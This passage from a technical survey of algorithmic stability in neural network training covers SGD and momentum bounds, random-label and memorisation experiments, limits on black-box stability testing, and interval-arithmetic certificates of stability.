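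They warn that these curves are approximations, not verified bounds, because nobody can check the width condition in general. For h hidden layers, the width must exceed a constant times (6ρ)^(6h+4), where ρ is the distance from the initial weights to some weights that fit the data well. With two hidden layers and ρ = 1, this factor is 6¹⁶, or nearly three trillion. A second theorem shows that, for noisy data, the test loss approaches the lowest achievable value at a rate of 1/√n, but with two hidden layers the width must grow like n⁹.

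Staying near the initial weights also limits what a network can learn efficiently. In the same paper, Taheri and colleagues study inputs with d coordinates, each 1 or −1, whose label is the product of the first two. Analyses in the near-initialisation regime need about d² examples for this task. A one-hidden-layer network trained with steps large enough to leave this regime needs only about d, up to logarithmic factors. The stability theorem does not cover those large steps.

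*Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) proves uniform stability for the stochastic Gauss–Newton method in the same regime. This method rescales each gradient using curvature estimates accumulated during training, so changing one training example changes both the gradient and its scaling. The bounds become tighter as the network gets wider and as the curvature estimates become better conditioned, meaning that no direction in weight space is nearly flat. The theorem does not apply to SGD, and it assumes smooth activations, a regression task, and an algorithm that projects the weights back into a bounded set at every step.

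### Slower decay for homogeneous networks

Ma and colleagues relax the 1/t condition without keeping the weights near their starting point. They consider *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all weights by a positive number s multiplies the output by s^H for some fixed H. A three-layer ReLU network without bias terms has H = 3. This rescaling never changes the predicted class, so the prediction depends only on the direction of the weight vector.

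A step of size η changes the direction of the weight vector w as much as a step of size η‖w‖^(H−2) would if w had length 1. For H = 3, this effective step size is η‖w‖. If ‖w‖ shrinks like 1/√t during training, steps of order 1/√t have an effective size of order 1/t, and the older proof applies to the directions.

The weights shrink because Ma and colleagues use the loss max(0, −yŷ), where y is the label (1 or −1) and ŷ is the output. This loss falls when the output on a misclassified example moves closer to zero, and it does not reward confidence in right answers. With cross-entropy, larger weights reduce the loss further once every training example is classified correctly. The theorem extends to some related losses, but it always uses training and test losses measured after rescaling the weights to length 1.

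It also assumes noisy labels and a training loss that never falls below half the lowest achievable test loss. This rules out networks that fit noisy training data perfectly. Ma and colleagues show that a condition like this is unavoidable, because if the training loss falls below that level, the gap between training and test loss is at least half the lowest achievable test loss.

The resulting bound scales with the number of steps T as T^(m₁/(m₁+1))/n, where m₁ replaces the earlier βc. By definition, m₁ is at least four times the ratio of the largest possible loss to the lowest achievable test loss, so it is never below 4. Ignoring constants, the permitted number of epochs grows like n^(1/m₁). For n = 50,000, this is 15 if m₁ = 4 and 1.3 if m₁ = 40. These figures assume a smooth loss. For ReLU networks, the theorem allows more than one pass only if the departure from smoothness shrinks to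 zero as n grows. The theorem permits larger steps, but it does not cover the many epochs of ordinary training.

### Networks with the smallest weights that fit the data

In *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) assume that training returns the ReLU network with the smallest weight norm among those that fit the training set exactly, so their analysis does not follow the optimiser. Earlier theorems link this solution to gradient descent with infinitesimal steps continued for ever. They criticise earlier SGD bounds for becoming vacuous when the number of steps far exceeds n, and for requiring the weights of the two networks to stay close when only their outputs matter.

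The main theorem of El Harzli and colleagues has two structural conditions. The first few layers must already form a stable sub-network, and the next layer's weight matrix must be close to rank one, so it passes on little more than a single number. The later layers then receive almost the same signal before and after one training example changes. Fitting the data with small weights also keeps that number away from zero, so a small change cannot flip its sign. El Harzli and colleagues also construct a case without the low-rank layer in which the sub-network is stable but the full network is not.

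The theorem derives the stability of a whole network from that of a sub-network, but it does not prove that the sub-network is stable. The bound also allows the instability to grow considerably. For example, if a ten-layer network's low-rank layer is the second and has rank exactly one, and matrices of norm at most 2 suffice to fit the data, the bound multiplies the sub-network's instability by a constant times 2¹⁹ (about 520,000).

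Their definition of stability compares the two networks' outputs at a fresh input, so it does not by itself bound the generalisation gap, just as hypothesis stability does not. Ordinary training also stops after finitely many steps, and no theorem guarantees that it is close to the minimum-norm solution by then.

### Momentum

Most people who train networks with SGD add *momentum*. They keep a running sum of past gradients, and at each step they multiply it by a number b below 1 (often 0.9), add the new gradient, and use the result to update the weights. Hardt and colleagues conjectured that momentum might speed up training but worsen generalisation.

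Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, prove stability for both standard forms of momentum, Polyak's and Nesterov's, with any constant b such that 0 ≤ b < 1. An earlier analysis of Polyak's form by Ramezani-Kebrya and co-authors needed strong convexity and, for typical settings, a b of at most about 1/√(nT), which is far below the values people use.

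Lei and colleagues also derive a bound that does not need the Lipschitz constant. For a non-negative β-smooth loss, the squared gradient norm is at most 2β times the loss, so gradients are small where the network fits well. Their bound on the average squared distance between the weights of the two runs is proportional to the sum of the training losses over all steps. The same sum appears in the bound for deep networks near initialisation.

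At a fixed step size, momentum can increase the bound on the distance by a factor of order 1/(1 − b)^(3/2), which is about 32 for b = 0.9. Part of this increase only reflects faster movement, because each gradient continues to act through later steps and its total effect is 1/(1 − b) = 10 times as large as in plain SGD. If we divide the step size by ten, the part of the squared-distance bound that grows with the number of epochs is exactly the same as without momentum, but the other part is still 36 times as large.

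Attia and Koren showed that Nesterov's method can become exponentially unstable even on a smooth convex loss. Lei and colleagues explain that this is compatible with the new theorem because the two results concern different settings. Attia and Koren study full-batch gradients, momentum that approaches 1 during training, and the worst possible pair of datasets. The new theorem concerns random single-example gradients, constant momentum, and an average over datasets. For random gradients and momentum that varies over time, Lei and colleagues prove that the average instability grows at most polynomially.

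The paper assumes a convex loss throughout, despite its general title. It also limits the step size to (1 − b)²/(β(1 + b)(3 − b)) for Polyak's form, which is 0.0025/β when b = 0.9. For a neural network, steps on shared examples could still drive the two runs apart, and momentum would carry that separation into later steps.

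## Can a network that memorises its training data be stable?

A network that memorises labels, like the procedure that stores its training photographs, is unstable on its training examples, even if its answers on new inputs hardly change. Whether stability can explain generalisation in such a network depends on which notion of stability we use and which datasets it has to cover.

### Training on random labels

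*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) trained standard classifiers on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with one drawn at random from the ten classes. The optimiser and its settings were the same as for the true labels. A random label has nothing to do with its image, so a network can fit it only by memorising it.

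| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With true labels, all four networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy. Fitting the random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels.

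The objection to uniform stability has three steps.

1. Uniform stability takes the worst case over all training sets, including those with random labels. Its value ε is therefore the same whether or not the labels we actually train on are correct.
2. The expected generalisation gap is at most ε for every data distribution. On random labels the small Inception has a gap of 90 percentage points, so ε is at least 0.9.
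3. On true labels the gap is about 14 points. A limit of 0.9 or more can't explain why it is so small.

The first step is true by definition, but the second depends on the loss. If training is deterministic and the loss is the error rate, the experiment is unnecessary, because Kutin and Niyogi's argument gives ε = 1 for any procedure that doesn't always return the same classifier. The experiment is useful for smoother losses, such as one minus the probability of the correct class. On random labels, the expected test loss is then exactly 0.9 for any network, and the training loss approaches zero once the network fits the labels confidently, so ε is again about 0.9 or more.

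The third step requires the procedure, including its stopping rule, to be the same in both cases. The objection holds if the rule is to train until the network gets every training label right. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) doesn't change this, because Inception fitted the random labels even with the penalty on.

These results are consistent with the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, which gives a small ε only when training is short or the steps shrink rapidly. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, read the experiment as evidence that people run SGD too long for it to be stable on every dataset.

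### What early stopping changes

Suppose training always stops after a fixed number of steps, by which time a network trained on random labels has fitted only 30 per cent of them. Its training error is 70 per cent and its test error 90 per cent, so we learn only that ε is at least 0.2. Random labels take longer to fit than true ones, so a network may well have learned most of the true labels at a point when it would have memorised few random ones.

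Another common stopping rule keeps the network with the lowest error on held-out examples. With purely random labels, that error stays near 90 per cent throughout training, so the rule might keep almost any network, including one that has hardly begun to memorise. We can then learn little about ε from the experiment. ε could still be large on other datasets, such as one where only some of the labels are random. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that networks trained to the end fitted such mixtures perfectly at every noise level they tried, but they didn't test which networks this rule would have kept.

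The objection therefore does not apply to some procedures that stop early, but others generalise without early stopping. On CIFAR-10, stopping early brought no benefit. On ImageNet without regularisers, test accuracy peaked at 63.16 per cent during training and ended at 59.80 per cent, though the peak is slightly overstated because it was picked on the test set. Kuzborskij and Lampert's theorem requires stopping after a single pass, which is much more restrictive. The review *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) calls this perhaps the theorem's most serious limitation, since test error often keeps falling over several passes.

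### Gradients that agree

One could answer this by using a notion of stability that depends on the data. On-average stability does, but it only restates the generalisation gap, and Zhang, Bengio and colleagues noted that it had proved hard to use. A better answer would identify a property of the data that makes training stable and that we can measure without a test set.

Chatterjee and Zielinski propose that stability depends on the agreement, or *coherence*, between the gradients of different examples. If many examples push the weights in the same direction, removing one of them changes the update only slightly.

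They illustrate this with a linear model that has six weights and four training examples. In the "real" dataset, each example has one feature of its own, and all four share another. In the "random" dataset, the shared feature is missing. Gradient descent starting from zero fits both datasets. On the real one, it gives the shared feature a weight of 0.8 and each example's own feature a weight of 0.2. If we drop one example and retrain, the shared weight becomes 0.75, so the model's output on the dropped example is still 75 per cent of the correct value. On the random dataset, the output on the dropped example falls to zero.

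Coherence at a given point in training is

α = ‖average gradient‖² / average of ‖gradient‖².

The value of α is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 1/m if m gradients of equal length are at right angles. We can therefore read mα as the number of examples, including itself, that a typical example helps in one step. In the illustration, mα is 2.5 for the real dataset and 1 for the random one.

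The bound adapts the two-run argument of Hardt and colleagues, in which the changed example can push the runs apart by up to 2ηL. Chatterjee and Zielinski replace the 2 with √(2(1 − α)), because the gradients of two random examples differ less, on average, when coherence is high. The result is

|expected gap| ≤ (L²/n) Σₜ ηₜ Gₜ √(2(1 − αₜ)),

where αₜ is the coherence just before step t, and Gₜ is the product of the growth factors 1 + ηₖβ over all later steps k. High coherence helps most early in training, since early differences have longest to grow.

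In the main experiment, they trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another on a copy in which noise replaced the images. As with random labels, a network can fit this data only by memorising it. They used plain SGD without regularisers and measured coherence (mα) on samples of 50,000 examples. On real images, mα rose from about 1 to a peak of about 40 within a few epochs and stayed around 20 while the loss fell. On noise, it usually stayed below 5. They also split real ImageNet images into those a network learns early and those it learns late. The early group had higher coherence and a smaller generalisation gap.

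AlexNet was a difficult case, because mα reached 40 even on noise. Measurements of each layer showed that, on noise, the first layer's gradients were still almost at right angles to one another, while the later layers' gradients pointed in similar directions. Chatterjee and Zielinski conclude that an average over the whole network is a crude measure. That is reasonable, but it also means that nobody could have inferred AlexNet's failure to generalise from the original measure alone.

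The bound is far too loose to account for any of these gaps. A peak of 40 among 50,000 examples means α = 0.0008, which lowers the factor √(1 − α) by 0.04 per cent. Halving that factor would require α = 0.75, with each example helping 37,500 others. The growth factors Gₜ also make the bound explode at constant step sizes, as in the older proof. Chatterjee and Zielinski call the bound "extremely loose" and useful only qualitatively. Their experiments provide better evidence, showing that real and noise data differ in coherence and that modifying optimisers to suppress disagreeing gradients reduces memorisation.

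### Why memorising can lower the test error

So far memorisation has looked like a defect that a theory of stability has to explain away. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that for many datasets it is necessary. The paper scores the memorisation of example i as

mem(i) = P(correct on xᵢ when trained on S) − P(correct on xᵢ when trained on S without example i),

with probabilities over the seed. Averaged over examples and training sets, this score equals the expected generalisation gap in error rate (strictly, with the test error taken at n − 1 examples). It is a signed form of leave-one-out stability.

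In this argument, a class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, which differ in species, pose or background. Most of them are rare, so a training set will contain many *singletons*, the only examples of their kind. If a singleton's label cannot be inferred from the rest of the data, the procedure must memorise it or get it wrong. When the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the distribution, memorising the label improves accuracy, because new examples of the same kind will turn up. When the example is an outlier, memorising it gains almost nothing. A single example is not enough to tell which case applies, so the best policy is to memorise all such labels.

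In the simplest version of the model, Feldman proves that

expected test error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (expected number of singletons the network gets wrong).

Here τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. For n = 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common has frequency proportional to 1/i), τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17 per cent of the examples are singletons, meaning the only example from their subpopulation. With ten balanced classes, a procedure that guesses the singletons' labels at random gets nine tenths of them wrong.

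| Procedure | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises singletons | 0% | 15% | 15 points |
| Guesses singletons | 15% | 22% | 7 points |

The second procedure is the more stable one and has half the gap, yet its test error is about 7 points higher.

The result depends on the data having a long tail. If few subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, τ is negligible and memorising helps little. With label noise, memorising a singleton still helps as long as its observed label is the most likely one, but memorising a wrong label in a well-represented subpopulation can do harm. The result also assumes that a network treats members of one subpopulation alike, so that learning one helps with the others. Feldman proves that this holds for some linear classifiers and argues that it is likely for deep networks.

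Networks trained with strong differential privacy cannot memorise individual labels, so comparing them with ordinary networks gives a rough check of how much accuracy is lost without memorisation. Feldman cites private networks that had a very small gap between training and test accuracy but reached only 98 per cent test accuracy on MNIST, against 99.2 per cent for the same models trained without privacy. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the private networks reached 82.7 per cent and the others 92.8 per cent. Private training also adds noise, so the lack of memorisation may not account for the whole loss.

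### Measuring memorisation with thousands of networks

Computing mem(i) directly means retraining many times without each example in turn, which takes about five million runs for 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated it with a few thousand runs per dataset. They trained each network on a random 70 per cent of the data, using 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST. For any one CIFAR-100 image, about 2,800 networks had trained on it and 1,200 had not. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates its memorisation score, with a standard error below 0.02. The same networks can be used for every image, and differences in seed and in the other training examples average out. However, the scores are for training sets of 70 per cent of the full size, and memorisation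 on the full set may be somewhat lower.

On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of the training examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them all and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number of random examples were removed. The high-scoring images were therefore more useful than average, even though they included ambiguous pictures and labelling errors as well as unusual views. But removing an example also removes whatever the network could have learned from it without memorising its label, so the 3.4-point drop is not an exact measure of the effect of preventing memorisation.

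The long-tail argument also implies that memorising a specific training example should help with specific test examples. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs on ImageNet, 1,015 on CIFAR-100 and only 35 on MNIST, where the images vary little. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, 2.92 per cent of the test set, and 1,298 of these were paired with only one training image.

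On CIFAR-100 they then removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2 per cent of the data. Test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent, and nearly all of the loss was on the paired test images. This is the strongest evidence for the theory, but I have two reservations. The training images were chosen for their effect on this test set, so removing them would probably reduce accuracy less on a new one. Also, the pairs with effects above 40 points were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from one session, so they reflect how people collected the dataset more than rare kinds of object. More than 80 per cent of the pairs had weaker effects.

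The same experiment shows that a network's test accuracy can be fairly stable when many training examples are removed, even though its predictions on many of those examples change a great deal. Training on 70 per cent of CIFAR-100 instead of all of it lowered test accuracy by only 3.6 points, from 75.9 to 72.3 per cent. But 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had scores above 0.25, which means that leaving one of them out lowered the chance of classifying it correctly by more than 25 points.

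A test that used less compute would have missed this. When Feldman and Zhang kept the lower layers from a network trained on all the data and retrained only the last layer on each subset, just 38 images scored above 0.25, because the lower layers already encoded the memorised labels.

Later work has extended the argument more than tested it. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applied the theory to language tasks, measuring memorisation with influence functions, which approximate the effect of one training example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of rare features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes an information-theoretic proof that near-optimal learning requires memorising singletons,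 but notes that it is unclear how closely the settings used in such proofs resemble typical datasets.

### Which procedures have tight bounds?

If good procedures have to memorise, perhaps no bound computed from the training data can be close to their true test error. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues prove several results of this kind in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023). They call a bound *uniformly tight* if it is close to the test error for every procedure and every data distribution.

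Their first result concerns bounds that use only the training set and the trained network. If the architecture has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, any estimate of the test error from these alone is off by about 1/8 or more for a large share of procedures and distributions. The result does not apply to stability bounds, because they also use the training procedure. For example, if a procedure ignores its data, its training error is an excellent estimate of its test error.

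For bounds that use the training procedure, there is a trade-off between learning well and being able to verify it, as parity functions show. A parity function is 1 if the number of ones among certain fixed input bits is odd and 0 otherwise, and any two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs. Suppose a procedure returns a parity function that fits the training set, but the set is too small to rule out all the others. The test error is 0 if the function is the right one and 1/2 if it is not, and the training data look the same either way. The best estimate of the test error is therefore 1/4, which is off by 1/4 in both cases. With 11 classes instead of two, the unavoidable error in the estimate rises to about 0.45.

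Testing on a held-out set would settle the matter, but that measurement comes after training. The theorem limits only what we can infer from the training set and a description of the procedure, without assumptions about the data.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* that training procedures whose preferences among solutions make them unstable have no tight generalisation bound, while those whose loss is sufficiently stable when several training examples are removed do have one. If stability means that the test loss barely changes, such a bound can be found by retraining the network without a random part of the training set and measuring its error on that part. This estimates the retrained network's test error, which is close to the original network's because the procedure is stable.

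Such a bound can hold even when the network memorises heavily. In the Zipf example, forgetting 100 singletons raises the expected test error by less than 0.1 percentage points, although the network may get most of those 100 examples wrong. In November 2025, Gastpar and colleagues listed open questions, including whether any single quantity is both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound.

### Stability does not say which hypotheses are good

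In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) raise a different objection, that the definition of uniform stability does not favour any kind of hypothesis over another. They start from a "no free lunch" theorem. If a function assigns one of k values to each input and we have seen its values on some inputs, then among all the functions that match those values, the same number assign each of the k values to any unseen input. A procedure can therefore beat chance only by preferring some functions in advance.

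They show that relabelling leaves the VC dimension of a set of classifiers unchanged, and the argument also works for uniform stability. Suppose every possible image has its own fixed, random reshuffling of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A new procedure reshuffles the training labels accordingly, trains the small Inception on them, and undoes the reshuffling in the network's predictions. Uniform stability covers all labellings, so the old and new procedures have exactly the same ε. But the network in the new procedure is in effect trained on random labels, so the procedure's test accuracy on real photographs would be about 10 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the old one.

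Coherence would distinguish the two procedures because it depends on the actual labels. It would measure that Inception's gradients agree on photographs with their true labels and disagree on photographs with reshuffled labels. However, the theory does not explain why this architecture should suit photographs. Ebtekar and colleagues look for the answer in a preference for short programs that can use all the information already available. No computer can run their formal version exactly, and they offer only preliminary evidence that modern AI systems approximate it.

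## Can the stability of a particular training procedure be verified?

Existing theorems give no useful value of ε for an ordinary network trained in the ordinary way, so finding one requires examining the procedure itself. We can estimate its average stability by retraining on several datasets, measuring how much the predictions change, and taking the mean. Certifying stability, which means giving a limit that holds with known confidence, is much harder. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2022) proves that retraining alone cannot certify stability unless the tester has far more data than one training set holds. Methods that follow the arithmetic of training step by step can certify it, but so far only for small networks.

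### What the tester may do

Kim and Barber treat the training procedure as a black box, meaning that the tester can run it but cannot read its code. The tester may choose any training set and seed for each run, resample the real data, simulate new examples, and use earlier results to design later runs. The tester cannot find the largest change over all possible replacement examples, because that would take infinitely many runs.

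The property to certify is (ε, δ)-stability, which means that removing one of the n training examples changes the prediction at a fresh input by more than ε in at most a share δ of cases. Even the storing procedure has this property, so certifying it would not by itself limit the generalisation gap. Kim and Barber are interested in it because some methods compute prediction intervals by leave-one-out retraining, and the guarantees for those intervals depend on this kind of stability.

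A test is *valid without assumptions* at level α if the tester wrongly certifies an unstable procedure with probability at most α, whatever the procedure and the data distribution. The *power* of the test is the probability of certifying a stable procedure. A tester who ignores the data and certifies 5 per cent of procedures at random has a valid test at level 0.05 with a power of 0.05, so a useful test needs power well above α.

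### Why ten clean runs prove so little

In the simplest test, the tester removes one example from each of several separate training sets and counts how many trials show a change above ε. Suppose the allowed rate of large changes is δ = 0.1, the level is α = 0.05, and a perfectly stable procedure shows no large change in ten trials. A procedure with a rate just above 0.1 would also show none with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so certifying every such result would exceed the 5 per cent error limit. To stay within that limit, the tester can certify only about one such result in seven, chosen at random, which gives a power of 0.05/0.35 ≈ 0.14.

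Luo and Barber prove that no cleverer black-box test can beat this. If the computing budget allows R runs on n examples, and δ* is the true rate of large changes, then

power ≤ α · ((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))ᴿ.

The table gives this limit for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1.

| Runs on n examples | Limit on power, δ* = 0 | Limit on power, δ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
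| 29 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.75 |

With an allowed rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, even a perfectly stable procedure needs 299 runs before the limit reaches 1.

The proof sets a trap for the tester.

1. Take a perfectly stable procedure and alter it on slightly more than a tenth of all seeds, chosen at random. On those seeds, training on n examples now gives predictions far from those of training on n − 1. The altered procedure is unstable, so a valid test certifies it with probability at most 0.05.
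2. The tester tries at most R seeds on n examples. With probability of about 0.9ᴿ, none of them is an altered one.
3. In that case the two procedures produce identical results, and the tester reaches the same verdict on both. Therefore 0.9ᴿ × power ≤ 0.05.

For deterministic procedures, Luo and Barber make the alteration take effect only when the training data contain certain patterns, and obtain nearly the same limit. This construction is artificial, but a procedure whose runs occasionally diverge on one dataset and not on a nearly identical one would behave similarly.

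### A separate limit from the amount of data

Unlimited computing power does not solve the problem if data are scarce. Suppose a procedure is perfectly stable except when its training set has exactly n = 50,000 photographs and includes one of a certain rare kind. Removing any one photograph from such a set, rare or not, greatly changes the procedure's predictions. If one photograph in 470,000 is of the rare kind, slightly more than one in ten training sets of that size will contain one, so the procedure is unstable at δ = 0.1. But a tester who has 50,000 photographs has about a 90 per cent chance of having none of that kind, in which case resampling them will never produce one.

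When N examples are available, the limit on power has the same form as before, with N/n in place of R. Usually N = n, because most people train on all the data they have. The limit is then 0.05/0.9 ≈ 0.056 for a perfectly stable procedure, hardly better than certifying at random. A tester with 50,000 labelled images could split them into 29 separate training sets of about 1,700 and certify stability at that size, but the result would not apply to training on all 50,000.

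Kim and Barber proved the data limit for inputs or labels with infinitely many possible values. Luo and Barber extended it to finite sets that are too large to search. CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, so a tester can try them all, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of its size. For inputs, both labelled and unlabelled images count towards the limit. Luo and Barber leave open whether any test can reach their limits when an exhaustive search is partly feasible.

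Kim and Barber show that the limit barely changes even when the tester can inspect each trained model completely, or when the procedure returns only linear models. This is because a training procedure can be complicated even when its output is simple. Finding a confidence bound on δ or ε is as hard as giving a yes-or-no answer.

### What the theorems leave possible

A few runs can be informative given assumptions about the distribution of the changes. Suppose that the root-mean-square change in the predicted probability of "cat" is 0.01 over ten trials. If the changes follow a normal distribution centred on zero, then with 95 per cent confidence their standard deviation is at most 0.016, and a change above 0.1 occurs less than once in a billion cases. Without that assumption, the same ten trials are compatible with changes above 0.1 in up to 26 per cent of cases. Estimates from K training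 sets with J seeds each also describe typical changes well but cannot exclude rare large ones.

A tester could also test for a weaker property. Kim and Barber suggest *data-conditional* stability, which takes the existing dataset as given and concerns only the effect of one further random example. They leave open how well a black-box test could detect it.

Held-out data directly measure how well one trained network performs, so this task does not require a stability certificate. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish this easy problem from evaluating the *procedure*, meaning its average test loss over training sets of size n. Evaluating the procedure faces the same kind of limit unless the available data far exceed n. Assuming that the procedure is stable generally does not remove the limit, unless it is so stable that it produces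 practically the same model from every training set.

The remaining options are to change the procedure or to analyse it using the known rules by which training updates the weights. Barber and Samworth study ways to change it by averaging, such as bagging, which guarantee a degree of stability for any underlying procedure.

### Enclosing every reachable network

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) compute a set that contains every network that training could have produced if up to k examples had been different. In the simplest version, this set is a box, with an interval of possible values for each weight. The seed, the order of the examples and the number of steps stay fixed.

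1. At the start, every weight has its known initial value, so all the intervals have zero width.
2. For each example in the batch, interval arithmetic runs forward through the network to bound the outputs, and then backward to bound each component of the gradient.
3. A clipping rule forces each component to lie between −γ and γ. The real training run must use the same rule, because otherwise a single strange example could have an arbitrarily large gradient.
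4. To find the highest possible average gradient for a weight, the algorithm drops the k examples with the lowest gradients and adds k new ones with gradient γ. It does the opposite for the lowest average.
5. The update then moves both ends of each interval, and the next step starts from the wider box.

Suppose every step uses all 500 training examples, the step size is 0.05, γ = 0.1 and k = 1. In the first step, replacing one example changes each average gradient by at most 0.2/500 = 0.0004, so each weight changes by at most 0.00002. Even if every example were different, no weight could move by more than 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 per step, or 1 over 200 steps.

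Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker derive stability bounds from these boxes. They run a test example z through the network with each weight represented by an interval, which gives a highest and a lowest possible loss. Any two networks in the box have losses at z that differ by at most the gap between these two values.

This analysis still holds for the rare photograph in the black-box proof, because clipping limits the effect of every possible replacement, including examples nobody has seen. It also avoids the problem of altered seeds by following the actual run for one known seed, so the certificate covers only that seed.

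### From one dataset to the distribution

Because the expected gap is an average over datasets, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also bound the stability of datasets other than the observed one, S, giving less weight to those further from S:

B = maximum over k of [bound on stability within k replacements of S] × e^(−βk).

The ideal version of B, calculated from the exact stability of every dataset, changes by a factor of at most e^β when one example changes. McDiarmid's inequality, applied to its logarithm, then shows that with probability at least 1 − δ over the observed dataset,

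expected gap ≤ B · exp(β√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8).

Here δ is the chance that the bound fails, not a rate of large changes. With the default β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the correction factor is about 3.9 for every n.

The algorithm for B works as follows.

1. Compute the box for k = n, which contains the network from every possible dataset, and bound the range M of all its losses. Use M as the initial stability bound for every k.
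2. Choose some other values of k, and compute the box for each.
3. For each box, average the loss widths over a separate validation set and add a margin for sampling error. Use the result for all smaller k where it improves the bound, because a box for 50 replacements also covers 20.
4. Apply the weights e^(−βk) and take the maximum.

Any number of boxes gives a valid bound, and more boxes make it tighter. The calculation took between 2 and 3.5 seconds for 100 values of k, with 500 training examples and 100 steps.

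Even so, with n = 500 and the default β, the bound can fall to a tenth of M only if the boxes give a value below M for up to about 80 simultaneous replacements. The best choice of β lowers this number to about 50, a tenth of the training set. The validation margin also matters. With 1,000 validation examples, 100 boxes and a 5 per cent failure rate, it is at least 1.9 per cent of M, and the default correction factor raises it to 7.5 per cent.

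These results limit the average gap over training sets. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also bound the gap for the network actually trained, but at n = 500 that bound is more than 55 times the largest certified difference in loss between any two networks in the k = n box. The bound would be useful only if training on completely different data hardly changed the losses.

### The experiments

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on four two-class tasks.

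| Task | What they trained | Training examples | What they varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons: two interleaved crescents of points in a plane | Network with 16 hidden units | 25 to 3,200 | Training-set size; 10 to 2,500 steps |
| MNIST: odd or even digit | Small network on 50 summary features of each image | 500 | 10 to 1,000 steps; 4 to 32 hidden units |
| ImageNet: animal or vehicle | Small network on features from a frozen ResNet-18 | 500 | 10 to 1,000 steps; 1 to 5 hidden layers |
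| Tweets: hate speech or not | Small network on the outputs of a frozen language model | 500 | 5 to 400 steps; clipping limit; language model |

In the last two tasks, the certificate covers only the small network on top of each language model. The language models' weights (Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B) never changed, so the method did not have to analyse their training.

The paper plots the bounds and the measured gaps but does not tabulate their values. On half-moons, the certified bounds were consistently tighter than Hardt and colleagues' bound calculated with proven constants. They were competitive with versions that use estimated constants and are therefore not guaranteed to hold. Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound, calculated with estimated constants, repeatedly fell below the true gap. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker say their bounds improve on earlier valid bounds by orders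 of magnitude. That is a real advance, but the earlier bounds are so loose for neural networks that even a much tighter bound may still be far from the gap.

The half-moons experiment also shows why worst-case stability is so pessimistic. In a search over a fine grid covering the plane, the point with the largest certified change in loss was far from the data. The experiments on images and tweets therefore average over validation examples.

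Those validation examples could also be used to measure the test error directly. The MNIST and ImageNet experiments had 1,000 of them, twice as many as the training examples. That would be enough to estimate the trained network's error rate with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. The certificate adds information about other training sets the same procedure might have received.

### Why the certificates loosen

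On ImageNet features, the bounds became looser as the network got deeper. Each layer multiplies uncertain inputs by uncertain weights, and interval arithmetic lets them all take their worst values at once. The intervals also allow a different set of k examples to change for each weight, when the same k examples must change for all of them.

Longer training adds to the problem, even when the real procedure is stable. In gradient descent on the quadratic loss ½aw² with ηa = 0.05, each step multiplies the true distance between two runs by 0.95. But interval arithmetic treats the weight and its gradient as if they could vary separately, so it subtracts the lowest gradient from the highest weight, and the width of the interval grows by a factor of 1.05 per step. After 200 steps, the true distance has shrunk to 0.000035 of its initial value, while the interval would be about 17,000 times its initial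 width if clipping did not limit its growth.

Larger batches help because each replaced example has less effect on the average gradient. Sosnin and colleagues also describe shapes that are more precise than boxes, including polytopes (regions with flat faces), which can represent relations between weights. The most precise version uses mixed-integer programming, but its optimisation problems are NP-hard.

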